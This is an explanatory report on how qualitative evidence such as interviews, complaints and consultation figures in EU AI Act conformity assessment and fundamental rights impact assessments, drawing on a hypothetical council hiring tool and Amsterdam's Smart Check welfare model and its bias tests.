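# Qualitative evidence in EU AI Act conformity assessment and fundamental rights impact assessments

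## How the AI Act checks high-risk systems, and where evidence enters

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and grades AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, sets no requirements for low-risk systems, and allows companies to sell high-risk systems only after showing that the systems meet a fixed list of requirements. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mainly to postpone the high-risk rules and reduce overlaps with other product law. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, consolidates the amended wording article by article.

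Some of the evidence the Act requires is numerical. Under Article 9(8), companies must test a high-risk system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance. But much of what people know about the harm these systems do comes from sources such as an interview with a rejected job applicant, a trade union's reply to a consultation, or a clerk's note that the rankings look wrong for people returning from parental leave. Qualitative evidence means findings like these, which are recorded mainly in words and not produced as a score by a defined test. Whether it counts depends on who holds it and which of the Act's procedures is under way.

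### A hiring tool and the people around it

Suppose a software company builds a program that ranks job applications, and a city council uses it to shortlist applicants. The company is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The council is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. A woman whose application the program ranks is an affected person. She did not buy the program, does not operate it and has no contract with the company. Under Article 26(11) the council must tell her that it is using the program on her, and without that notice she could hardly complain about it.

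The program is a high-risk AI system because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, which National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Under Article 6(3), a provider can argue that a system used in one of these areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, and a program that ranks applicants on their personal records will normally do so.

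A system can also be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. The high-risk rules apply when an AI system is either a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I or itself such a product, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that toys, radio equipment and medical devices, in Section A of the annex, come directly under the Act's high-risk rules, while cars, aircraft and trains, in Section B, meet AI requirements mainly through their own sector laws. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, as the law firm Cooley (2026) notes.

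### Two routes through conformity assessment

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. Those requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, cover risk management, training and test data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 43, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, sets out two ways to show compliance. The provider can check its own work, which the Act calls internal control, or a notified body can examine the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to do these assessments.

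Article 43(2) prescribes internal control for every Annex III area except biometrics, so the hiring tool goes through internal control. The company assembles the file, judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable, draws up its own declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking.

A provider of a biometric system may take either route if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards in full. It must go to a notified body if it has applied them only in part, or if neither harmonised standards nor common specifications (the Commission's substitute for them) exist. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a market surveillance authority does the notified body's job. This public authority otherwise supervises AI systems on the market and in use, and can order their correction or withdrawal.

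Products in Annex I, Section A follow the procedure in their own sector law, and the Section 2 requirements become part of that assessment. This does not always involve a notified body, even though the product's AI is high-risk only if the sector law requires third-party assessment. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 20 that where sector law lets a manufacturer choose a procedure based on harmonised standards, the manufacturer keeps that choice when the product includes high-risk AI. To use a procedure without a third party, the manufacturer must also have applied standards or common specifications covering all the Section 2 requirements. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, the AI is still high-risk if the manufacturer chooses such a procedure.

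In hiring, schooling and welfare, no outsider has to read the provider's file before the system goes on sale. If interviews with applicants reveal a problem during development, the provider, which wants to sell the system, decides how much weight to give them. A competent authority can demand the file later through a reasoned request under Article 21. The Commission may also move these areas to the notified-body route under Article 43(6), but it must consider how well internal control has protected fundamental rights and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

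### What a harmonised standard changes

Section 2 uses general words, requiring the remaining risk to be "acceptable" and data to be "sufficiently representative". Harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, turn such words into technical specifications. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity. Under Article 40(1), the law then presumes that the provider's system meets the Act's requirements, but only those the standard covers. An annex to each such standard maps these requirements to the standard's clauses. The Commission says the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so that public authorities have to disprove conformity.

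What a standard accepts as proof therefore matters a lot. If a risk management standard let a provider satisfy Article 9 without speaking to anyone affected, an authority with troubling interviews would have to use them to rebut a presumption of conformity. That is harder than weighing the interviews with no presumption in the provider's favour.

The standards are late. The Commission requested them from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and the two missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By the time of that update, one had appeared, EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that providers who implement it will benefit from a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the Act's quality management article. The legal basis for this is slightly unclear.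 Article 17 is in Section 3, but for high-risk systems Article 40(1) grants a presumption only for Section 2. The amended Article 40(2), on what the Commission must request, mentions both sections. Either way, EN 18286 gives no presumption on risk management, data or human oversight. If the rules applied now, a provider of a biometric system would have no choice of conformity assessment route.

### Why a FRIA finding does not enter the conformity file

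Article 27 requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use an Annex III system. The assessment covers whom the system is likely to affect, what harm they risk and what the deployer will do about it. The duty applies to public bodies, private entities providing public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. The city council must therefore complete one for its hiring tool, though an ordinary retailer using the same program would not have to.

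Article 27 is in Section 3 of Chapter III, among the duties of providers and deployers, whereas conformity assessment tests the provider's system against Section 2. Suppose the council interviews past applicants for its FRIA and learns that the program ranks people lower if they have had long sick leave. Under Osborne Clarke's text of Article 27, the council must notify the market surveillance authority of the results on a standard template. The article does not require it to send them to the provider or to a notified body, and the provider finished its conformity assessment before it sold the council the software. The council does use information from the provider. It must take the provider's instructions for use into account, and in similar cases it may rely on an impact assessment that the provider has already made.

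The finding can still reach the company's file indirectly. Once the system is in use, Article 26(5) obliges the council to monitor it and, where relevant, to inform the provider. Article 9(2)(c) obliges the provider to evaluate risks that emerge from post-market monitoring, which is the provider's own collection and review of experience with the system after release. The authority that received the FRIA could also ask the company to demonstrate conformity. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Each of these steps needs someone to pass the finding on and a recipient who sees that it bears on Section 2.

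Some findings do not belong in the provider's file. Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. If the ranking model penalises sick leave, the company is responsible for addressing that. The company can also warn the council in its instructions against rejecting everyone below rank fifty without opening their applications, but only the council can stop that practice.

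### Three jobs for evidence in words

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Somebody has to notice that a harm is possible before anyone can estimate either. Qualitative evidence can therefore reveal a risk, show how serious the harm is, and show how often it happens, though it is much better at some of these than at others.

A single account can be enough to reveal a risk. When one applicant explains that the program counted her two years of cancer treatment as idle time, the provider can start investigating this as a "known" risk under Article 9(2)(a) without a sample. Engineers who had never thought of illness as a cause of gaps in a CV would not have tested for this problem.

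Judging how serious a harm is requires detail that interviews supply and scores usually lack. An error rate does not show whether a wrongly rejected applicant was delayed by a week or lost a career. Similar detail is needed for several of the criteria in Article 7(2), which the Commission must apply when it considers adding a new use to Annex III. These include how intense the harm is, whether people can realistically opt out, and how unequal the power is between them and the deployer.

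Complaints are weak evidence of how often a problem occurs. Estimating frequency requires a count of cases and a count of the people exposed, and complaints rarely come with the second number. Ten complaints would be alarming if there were 200 applicants, but with 200,000 they might be noise, or might mean that few of the other applicants knew a program had ranked them. An account can still help the provider decide what to measure. The provider can then change the length of a gap in otherwise identical applications and measure how the rank changes.

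The Act expressly admits written accounts as evidence of harm in one place, Article 7(2), whose criteria include harms and significant concerns demonstrated by "reports or documented allegations submitted to national competent authorities". These criteria are for classifying a whole category of use, though. Section 2 has no equivalent provision for judging one company's system, but it doesn't exclude such accounts either.

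Under the amended articles, as consolidated by Osborne Clarke, whether anyone must act on an account depends heavily on who collected it. The European Parliament and Council added a power concerning complaints for the Commission's AI Office, which supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group.

| Evidence | Who collects it | Article that lets it in | Who reads it | Must anyone act on it? |
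|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation with affected people | The provider during development, or the deployer for a FRIA; neither Article 9 nor Article 27 obliges them to consult | Article 9(2)(a) for the provider; Article 27(1)(c) and (d) for the deployer | The provider, and a notified body if the route involves one; for FRIA results, the market surveillance authority | Only once it has become an identified risk. The provider must then adopt measures (Article 9(2)(d)); the deployer must plan what to do if the harm occurs (Article 27(1)(f)) |
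| Deployer observation | The deployer's staff, including those who oversee the system | Article 26(5), then Articles 72 and 9(2)(c) on the provider's side | The provider; also the market surveillance authority if there is a serious incident or a risk in the sense of Article 79(1) | Yes, above a threshold. On an Article 79(1) risk the deployer must report it and suspend use, and the provider must investigate (Article 20(2)) |
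| Complaint | The deployer, through the complaint mechanism described in its FRIA; the market surveillance authority or the AI Office | Article 27(1)(f) for the deployer's mechanism; Article 85 for complaints to authorities | Whoever received it; the provider only if somebody passes it on | The AI Office may investigate but need not (Article 75a(2)). The provider must act if the complaint gives it reason to think the system breaches the Act (Article 20(1)) |

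### When the rules apply

The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the amended Article 113 delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These sections contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems, and the duties of providers and deployers, including the FRIA. They apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

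Systems already on the market before those dates stay outside the Act unless someone changes their design significantly. Article 111(2) makes an exception for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Cooley treats 2030 as the deadline for public-sector systems generally. The provision is more naturally read as applying that deadline only to older systems, because its opening sentence covers only systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules applied. On that reading, a hiring tool first sold in 2028 must comply from the start, and the 2030 deadline applies to the one the council has been using since 2025.

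There is also a dispute over when Article 72, on post-market monitoring, and Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, apply. According to Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, both have applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of Annex I, Section A systems such as medical devices. The wording of Article 113 gives this reading some support, because the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and these two articles are elsewhere in the Act.

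The claim does not hold in practice, because no provider of an Annex I system yet has to monitor or report anything under Articles 72 and 73, even though the articles may formally apply. Both articles concern high-risk systems, and Article 6, which decides what is high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Mondaq reports that the Commission's draft guidelines confirm the delay for both of Article 6's classification routes. Article 111(2) is an even stronger reason. Under it, the maker of a diagnostic device that went on sale in September 2026, before the high-risk rules apply, will not have to follow those rules until it significantly redesigns the device after August 2028, or until 2030 if the device is meant for public authorities.

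Article 85, which covers complaints, also lies outside the postponed sections, so the rejected applicant can already complain to her market surveillance authority. However, the high-risk requirements do not apply to the company that built the ranking program until December 2027, so it cannot yet be in breach of them.

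## What the law says about consulting affected people

The city council must complete its FRIA before it first uses the hiring tool, but it can lawfully do so without speaking to any job applicants. Article 27 does not include consultation in its list of what the assessment must contain. The Act comes closest to requiring consultation in recital 96, part of the explanatory text before the articles, but this recital lets the deployer decide whether to consult.

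### Which deployers must make a FRIA

Article 27(1) requires public bodies and private providers of public services to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for high-risk systems in every Annex III area except critical infrastructure. Other deployers need one only if they use AI to score people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. A bank that scores loan applicants therefore always needs a FRIA, as Cyber Security 360's *DPIA, LIA e FRIA* points out. Mishcon's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* sets out Article 27(1) beside the related recitals.

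Recital 96 names education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where private entities may provide public services. Some cases remain doubtful, such as a commercial landlord who lets a few flats at social rents. ENNHRI, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, has suggested that the Commission clarify whom the duty covers.

The FRIA requirement covers only Annex III systems, so a public hospital can use an AI diagnostic tool without a FRIA if the tool is high-risk only because it is a medical device under Annex I.

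### What the assessment must contain

Article 27(1) lists six elements. A number alone could satisfy only one of them, element (b).

| Element | Could a number satisfy it? | What the council might write |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The deployer's processes in which it will use the system | No | How clerks get from the ranked list to a shortlist |
| (b) The period and frequency of use | Yes | Two years, with about forty recruitment rounds a year |
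| (c) The categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect | No, though a headcount shows how large each group is | Applicants, including people returning to work after illness |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to those groups | In part. Shortlisting rates by group help to show how probable a harm is, but somebody has to name the harm and judge how serious it is | People with long sick leave lose interviews for jobs they could do |
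| (e) How the deployer will carry out human oversight | No, though the minutes available per application would be a useful detail | Who may overrule a ranking, and on what grounds |
| (f) What the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms | No, though a threshold can trigger a measure | Who reopens a recruitment round, and where an applicant can complain |

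A FRIA is therefore mostly prose, but an official could cover everything on the list using only the provider's instructions and some knowledge of the personnel department, without including anything from an interview, an observation or a complaint. Consultation would help most with (c) and (d), because an official who has never had a long illness may not think of sick leave.

The provider's information is the only source that Article 27 requires the deployer to take into account for element (d). Under Recital 96, which is broader, deployers should consider any information relevant to a proper assessment, "including but not limited to" the provider's instructions. If the council already has letters from applicants about an earlier trial of the program, the applicants could reasonably argue from the recital that the council should read them, but it would not have to look for more.

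Article 27(2) lets a deployer rely on an earlier FRIA or an assessment by the provider in "similar cases", but does not define that term. A council could reuse a neighbour's assessment, including anything the neighbour learned from applicants, but it could also reuse one for which nobody had spoken to applicants. Elements (c) and (d) limit this somewhat, because they concern the groups affected in the specific context of use. A FRIA from a university town, where most applicants are in their twenties, would be a poor guide to the risks in a town where many applicants are returning to work in their fifties.

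A deployer must update the information when it "considers" that one of the elements has changed or is out of date. Because the duty depends on the deployer's own judgement, an applicant who notices a new problem first has to persuade the council that something has changed.

Deployers may be exempt from notifying the market surveillance authority of their FRIA results in cases covered by Article 46(1), which allows a system to be used before conformity assessment for exceptional reasons such as public security. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve or reply to the FRIAs it receives. Agenda Digitale's *AI Act, perché la Fria diventa centrale per i diritti fondamentali* describes the FRIA as a self-assessment with no mandatory external check.

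### Recital 96 and its legal weight

Under recital 96, deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, to collect the information they need for the assessment. These include representatives of the groups that the system is likely to affect, independent experts and civil society organisations. They could help with the assessment and with designing measures to take if a risk materialises. According to the recital, involving them may be particularly suitable in the public sector.

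Recital 96 uses "should" for the steps that Article 27 makes compulsory, such as carrying out the assessment, identifying the risks and notifying the authority, but "could" for involving stakeholders. The difference looks deliberate. ENNHRI reads the recital generously when it writes that it highlights the importance of including these groups.

Recital 96 would not create a duty to consult even if its verb were firmer, because it is part of the Act's preamble. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble to an EU act has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions. Courts do use recitals to interpret ambiguous articles, so a court could refer to recital 96 when deciding what a proper account of "specific risks of harm" involves. But it could not find the council in breach merely for consulting nobody.

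A critic of the council would have a stronger argument if its FRIA mentioned no risk to people with long sick leave, although any disability organisation could have named one. A market surveillance authority could then find that the council had failed to identify the specific risks that element (d) requires. Recital 96 would support that finding because it describes an obvious way for the council to have learned of them. The breach would still be the failure to identify the risks, so a council that guessed the right ones without consulting anyone would not breach element (d).

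### What Parliament proposed in 2023

The Commission's original proposal for the Act contained no FRIA. Agence Europe reported that in a June 2022 committee debate, Brando Benifei, one of the members steering the Act through Parliament, called this a crucial omission. Parliament then added its own, Article 29a, in the amendments it adopted on 14 June 2023. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records the vote as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions.

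*Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act* (Lawrence-Archer, 2023), a legal opinion published by the campaign group Avaaz, reproduces that article in full. Its fourth paragraph required the deployer to notify relevant stakeholders and, "to best extent possible", to involve representatives of the people the system was likely to affect, such as equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, social partners (trade unions and employers' organisations) and data protection agencies. The deployer had to give these bodies six weeks to respond. Small and medium-sized enterprises could choose whether to do any of this, and public authorities could be exempt in exceptional cases.

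Article 29a was also stricter in other ways. It covered private deployers of Annex III systems in general, so the retailer using the same hiring tool would have needed a FRIA too. A deployer that could not produce a detailed plan to mitigate the risks would have had to refrain from using the system. If circumstances changed, deployers would have had to do a new assessment, whereas the final Act only requires them to update the information.

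Parliament's version would have required the council to contact a trade union and an equality body and wait for their answers. It would not have given a rejected applicant the right to speak for herself, and the phrase "to best extent possible" would have let the council justify doing less. Still, it went much further than the final Act. The legislators considered a consultation duty with a deadline and a list of bodies, but adopted only the option in recital 96. This history makes it hard to argue that Article 27 implicitly requires consultation.

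### Borrowing from a data protection assessment

The council will probably also have to prepare a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires one from any organisation that decides how and why to process personal data, if the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Cyber Security 360 notes that innovative systems that evaluate people almost always meet this condition.

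Under Article 35(9) of the GDPR, an organisation "shall seek the views of data subjects or their representatives" where appropriate, without prejudice to commercial or public interests or to security. Data subjects are the people whose personal data it processes. This is a duty, though a conditional one, so it goes further than recital 96. Lawrence-Archer thinks the requirement has no practically enforceable meaning because the GDPR does not define "where appropriate". That is a little too strong. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities expected organisations that decide against seeking views to record their reasons, and a regulator can at least check whether they did. But a council that gives "disproportionate" as its only reason has probably done enough to avoid trouble with the regulator.

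The 2026 amendment ties the FRIA more closely to the DPIA. Until then, where a DPIA already met one of the obligations in Article 27, the FRIA was to "complement" it. Under the new paragraph 4, the deployer may cross-reference the relevant sections of the DPIA in the FRIA or copy them into it. The new paragraph 5 requires the AI Office's template to allow both where relevant. *Article 27* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and new wording together. The European Parliament and Council gave no reason for the change in any of the amending regulation's 47 recitals. Cyber Security 360 sees no change of direction, since the legislators still assume that the DPIA comes first and the FRIA draws on it.

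A FRIA can include what people said by cross-referring to a DPIA, but this does not create a duty to ask them. Article 27(4) applies when a DPIA already meets one of the article's obligations, which include identifying specific risks but not consulting affected people. If the council interviewed applicants for its DPIA and heard about the sick leave problem, it can use that part of the DPIA for element (d).

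There may be no passage on people's views to borrow from a DPIA. Article 35(7) of the GDPR requires a DPIA to describe the processing, assess its necessity and proportionality, assess the risks, and set out the measures to address them. The duty to seek views is in a separate paragraph, so a DPIA can include all four items without recording anyone's views. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, published a draft DPIA template in 2026. According to Mondaq's *EDPB Adopts Common DPIA Template*, the template breaks down the information needed for those four items, and organisations are free to use another method.

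A consultation limited to data subjects may also miss people who matter for a FRIA, because element (c) of the FRIA covers everyone the system is likely to affect. For example, when a benefits office's program wrongly flags a father's claim, his children lose the money too, even if the program processes no data about them.

Consultation for a DPIA may also cover only a narrow range of risks. Lawrence-Archer found that official guidance in France, the Netherlands and Ireland concentrated on data security and confidentiality. The Irish examples of risk included improper disclosure and keeping data too long, but not discrimination by an algorithm. He also quotes the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, who observed in 2022 that data protection rules still focus on traditional concerns, such as limiting what organisations use data for and obtaining informed consent. Lawrence-Archer concedes that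 he cannot prove DPIAs neglect other rights, because organisations rarely publish their DPIAs. Guidance from three countries is weak evidence of what happens in the other member states, but it does suggest which risks a busy official would record.

His opinion was a reply to people who thought the FRIA redundant because DPIAs, the provider's risk management and incident reporting already protected fundamental rights. His strongest answer is that the risk depends on how a system is used. A program that predicts problem-solving skill could set the starting level in an online game, where a mistake hardly matters, or sort applicants for jobs in public administration. Only the deployer knows which use it intends, so the provider cannot do the whole assessment for it. His examples of AI that uses no personal data, such as a railway adjusting fares from anonymised passenger numbers, carry less weight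 under the final Act, because the uses that now require a FRIA mostly involve judging individuals, and for these a DPIA will usually exist. The council will find it difficult to decide how much of the DPIA to reuse.

Copying the relevant parts of the DPIA into the template is better than cross-referring to them if someone is meant to read what applicants said. Article 27(3) requires the council to send the authority the completed template but does not mention the DPIA. An official who finds only a reference to "section 4.2 of the DPIA" would have to request that document to learn that applicants had raised a problem.

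### The template that is still missing

How many deployers consult affected people will depend largely on the questionnaire that Article 27(5) requires the AI Office to develop. If it includes a question about whom the deployer consulted, many deployers will consult someone, or at least have to write down that they did not. The AI Office appears not to have published the questionnaire in any form by early October 2026. Before the 2026 amendment, Agenda Digitale reported that it was missing, and Cyber Security 360, writing after the amendment took effect on 27 July, still describes it as something the AI Office has to prepare.

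Article 27(5) sets no deadline for the questionnaire, which is meant to help deployers comply "in a simplified manner". It also does not instruct the AI Office on consultation. The AI Office could still include a question about it, because recital 96 at least treats consultation as a suitable way of collecting information. It could hardly make the answer compulsory, because a form cannot add a duty that the legislators left out.

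The Commission could also explain what good consultation looks like in guidelines. The amended Article 96(1)(a) requires it to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but not on Article 27. ENNHRI has still asked for FRIA guidelines that cover the method of assessment and what different rights mean in practice. It also wants a public consultation on the template.

### How a FRIA should consult

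ENNHRI, which represents nearly 50 national human rights institutions, made ten recommendations to the Commission on FRIAs, including that it require "meaningful stakeholder engagement throughout the FRIA process". Deployers would have to involve the people a system may affect, with particular attention to those at risk of vulnerability or marginalisation, and consult them again over the system's life. In support, ENNHRI cites the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which treat consultation as part of checking for human rights risks, and HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights. Both are useful models for a FRIA template, but neither makes consultation compulsory under Article 27.

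ENNHRI also asks that anyone who carries out a FRIA have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does. It worries that organisations will save effort by handing the FRIA to their data protection officer. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) based on interviews with providers, deployers and experts, gives some reason for concern. FRA found that many people who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to carry out a systematic assessment.

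Consulting affected people would not provide this missing expertise. An applicant can explain that the program treated her illness as idle time, but she may not know that this might be indirect discrimination on grounds of disability. A lawyer would recognise the legal problem but might never hear about the illness. The council needs both, and if it can afford only one, it should choose based on whether it lacks facts or people who can interpret them.

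The usual objections to compulsory consultation are that it costs money, takes time and easily becomes a formality. The cost objection has some merit for a small municipality that runs a few recruitment rounds a year, and Parliament evidently accepted a similar argument when it exempted smaller businesses. But the reuse rule in Article 27(2) could reduce the cost. Ten councils using the same program could share the cost of one good set of interviews, and each could check whether its own applicants differ from the people interviewed.

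Delay is a weaker objection. Six weeks is short when a council might use a hiring tool for years, and the council can begin while it is still choosing a supplier. The delay would matter more if every update to an assessment required another six-week wait.

The risk of token consultation is more serious, and the structure of Article 27 adds to it. The council needs a FRIA only before first use, when it has probably already signed the contract. Element (f) covers what the council will do if a harm occurs, and the final Act dropped Parliament's rule that a deployer without a plan to mitigate the risks must not use the system. Applicants consulted at that stage could improve the complaints form but would have little chance of stopping the purchase.

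As a partial answer, ENNHRI suggests adding HUDERIA's "zero questions" to the AI Office's template. The questions are whether AI is the most appropriate solution, whether the organisation considered alternatives without automation, and what would happen if it did not use the system. The organisation has to ask them before it buys anything, when an objection from applicants could still change the decision. The AI Office could include the questions, but it could not force a council to consult applicants before answering them.

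### What becomes public

Part of the FRIA becomes public if the deployer is a public authority. Article 49(3) requires public authorities to register their use of most Annex III systems in an EU database. Annex VIII lists what they must enter, including a summary of the FRIA's findings and, where applicable, a summary of the DPIA. The GDPR does not require anyone to publish a DPIA, so the AI Act gives people more access to what a public authority found.

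The annex requires only that the summary cover the findings. If the council concluded that the program disadvantages people with long sick leave, it should include that conclusion, but it need not disclose whether it relied on interviews or only on the provider's manual. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a FRIA was based on consultation unless the council volunteers the information.

Other deployers disclose less. A private bank must carry out a FRIA for its credit scoring but has no duty to register, because it is not a public authority. Police, migration and asylum authorities register in a closed section of the database, and Article 49(4) does not require them to include a FRIA summary. A bad decision by one of these authorities can do serious harm, and the people affected often have little chance of finding out how the authority made it.

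ENNHRI wants deployers to publish the fullest version of the FRIA they can, with narrow exceptions for trade secrets and national security. It bases this on the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, arguing that people need to know about a risk before they can challenge its consequences.

Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights law, such as equality bodies, can already see more than the summary. Under the amended Article 77, they can obtain documents made under the Act when they need them for their work. They get these from the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the deployer if necessary. By ENNHRI's count, at least 15 member states have given their national human rights institution this power. An equality body investigating the hiring tool could therefore read the council's whole FRIA, including any comments from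 applicants.

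## What consultation has found in completed assessments

No deployer has yet had to complete a FRIA under Article 27, so evidence on what consultation achieves comes from organisations that assessed their systems voluntarily or under national rules. The best documented case is Smart Check, a welfare-fraud model that Amsterdam abandoned in 2023, before the AI Act became law. What benefit recipients said in that case can be compared with the results of later tests.

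### How organisations assess their systems now

Many organisations do not yet have a rights assessment that consultation could improve. FRA based its 2025 report on 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. None of the interviewed providers or deployers of potentially high-risk systems assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. Their risk assessments mostly concerned data protection, technical matters, or legal and business risks, though some also looked for bias.

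The 38 interviews, spread over five countries and five areas, are too few to show how common good practice is in any one country or area. But if structured assessments had been widespread, a sample of this size would probably have included one. Timing partly explains the result, because FRA held the interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025, when the duties did not yet apply and many interviewees were waiting for guidance.

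FRA also found that people who spoke about the same system sometimes disagreed over whether it was high-risk, possibly because some knew more than others about the system and the Act. If one official writes an assessment alone, it will contain only one of those views.

### Smart Check and the Participation Council

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces the account by MIT Technology Review, which investigated Smart Check with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and a Dutch newspaper. Lighthouse Reports published its own tests of the model in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

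When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare benefits, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass a suspicious one to the city's investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. According to figures from a city official, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. From 2019 the city worked on a model to take over the caseworker's screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations. It projected that this would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

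The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of algorithm that lets staff see how each characteristic affects the score. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

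Under the AI Act such a system would be high-risk, because it helps a public authority decide who receives essential benefits. The city would be both provider and deployer, so the organisation that keeps the risk management file would already have what recipients said during a FRIA. When a council buys its software, the supplier keeps that file and does not automatically receive what recipients tell the council.

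Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, the city's Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of which approved the project. It also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other people from outside government. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with its members twice more. As a result, the city reduced the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, including age.

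The members still opposed the experiment after the changes. In March 2022 the Council wrote that it "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". The Council argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It then stopped taking part, and the city continued the experiment.

Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubts that any version would have satisfied the Council, because there was "too much emotion" in it about the benefits system. He may be right about the outcome, but the proportionality argument used a figure that the city could check and answer. One possible answer was that the 3% counted only fraud, while Smart Check looked for any incorrect application, including honest mistakes that leave people in debt when they have to repay money. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social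 Assistance Fairer and More* (2025) reports that the project's aim was to prevent such debts.

### What the tests showed before the pilot

The city's analysts got their first results in May 2022, two months after the Council's letter. They had run the model on the previous year's applications, and experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and how the two groups compare depends heavily on the measure used.

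| Measure | What it compares | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of each group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people as a share of those in the group who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in the group whom the model flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

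The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but it disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the last because flags on them were more often wrong.

The table implies that about 60% of applications from non-Dutch applicants counted as worth investigating, compared with 47% from Dutch applicants. When these rates differ, no model that makes mistakes can perform equally for both groups on every measure. If the false positive rates are equal, the group with the higher proportion of blameless members will have a larger share of its members wrongly flagged, so the groups can't match on both the share flagged and the false discovery rate. The 60% and 47% are open to doubt because the city admitted that its staff had to use subjective judgement when labelling cases as worth investigating.

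Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the harm of being investigated without cause evenly across groups. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. To choose, the city had to judge how bad a needless investigation is for the person investigated, which no test could settle. Benefit recipients know more about that than data scientists do. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist quoted by the Pulitzer Center, says that such systems work only when people accept them.

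To correct the bias, the analysts changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the reverse for the other cases. The table below shows which applicants each process wrongly flagged more often.

| Process | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
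| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants more often | Women more often |
| First model | Non-Dutch applicants 30% more often; applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one | Men 14% more often |
| Reweighted model before the pilot | Western and non-Western applicants almost equally | Men still more often |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch applicants more often | Women 22% more often |

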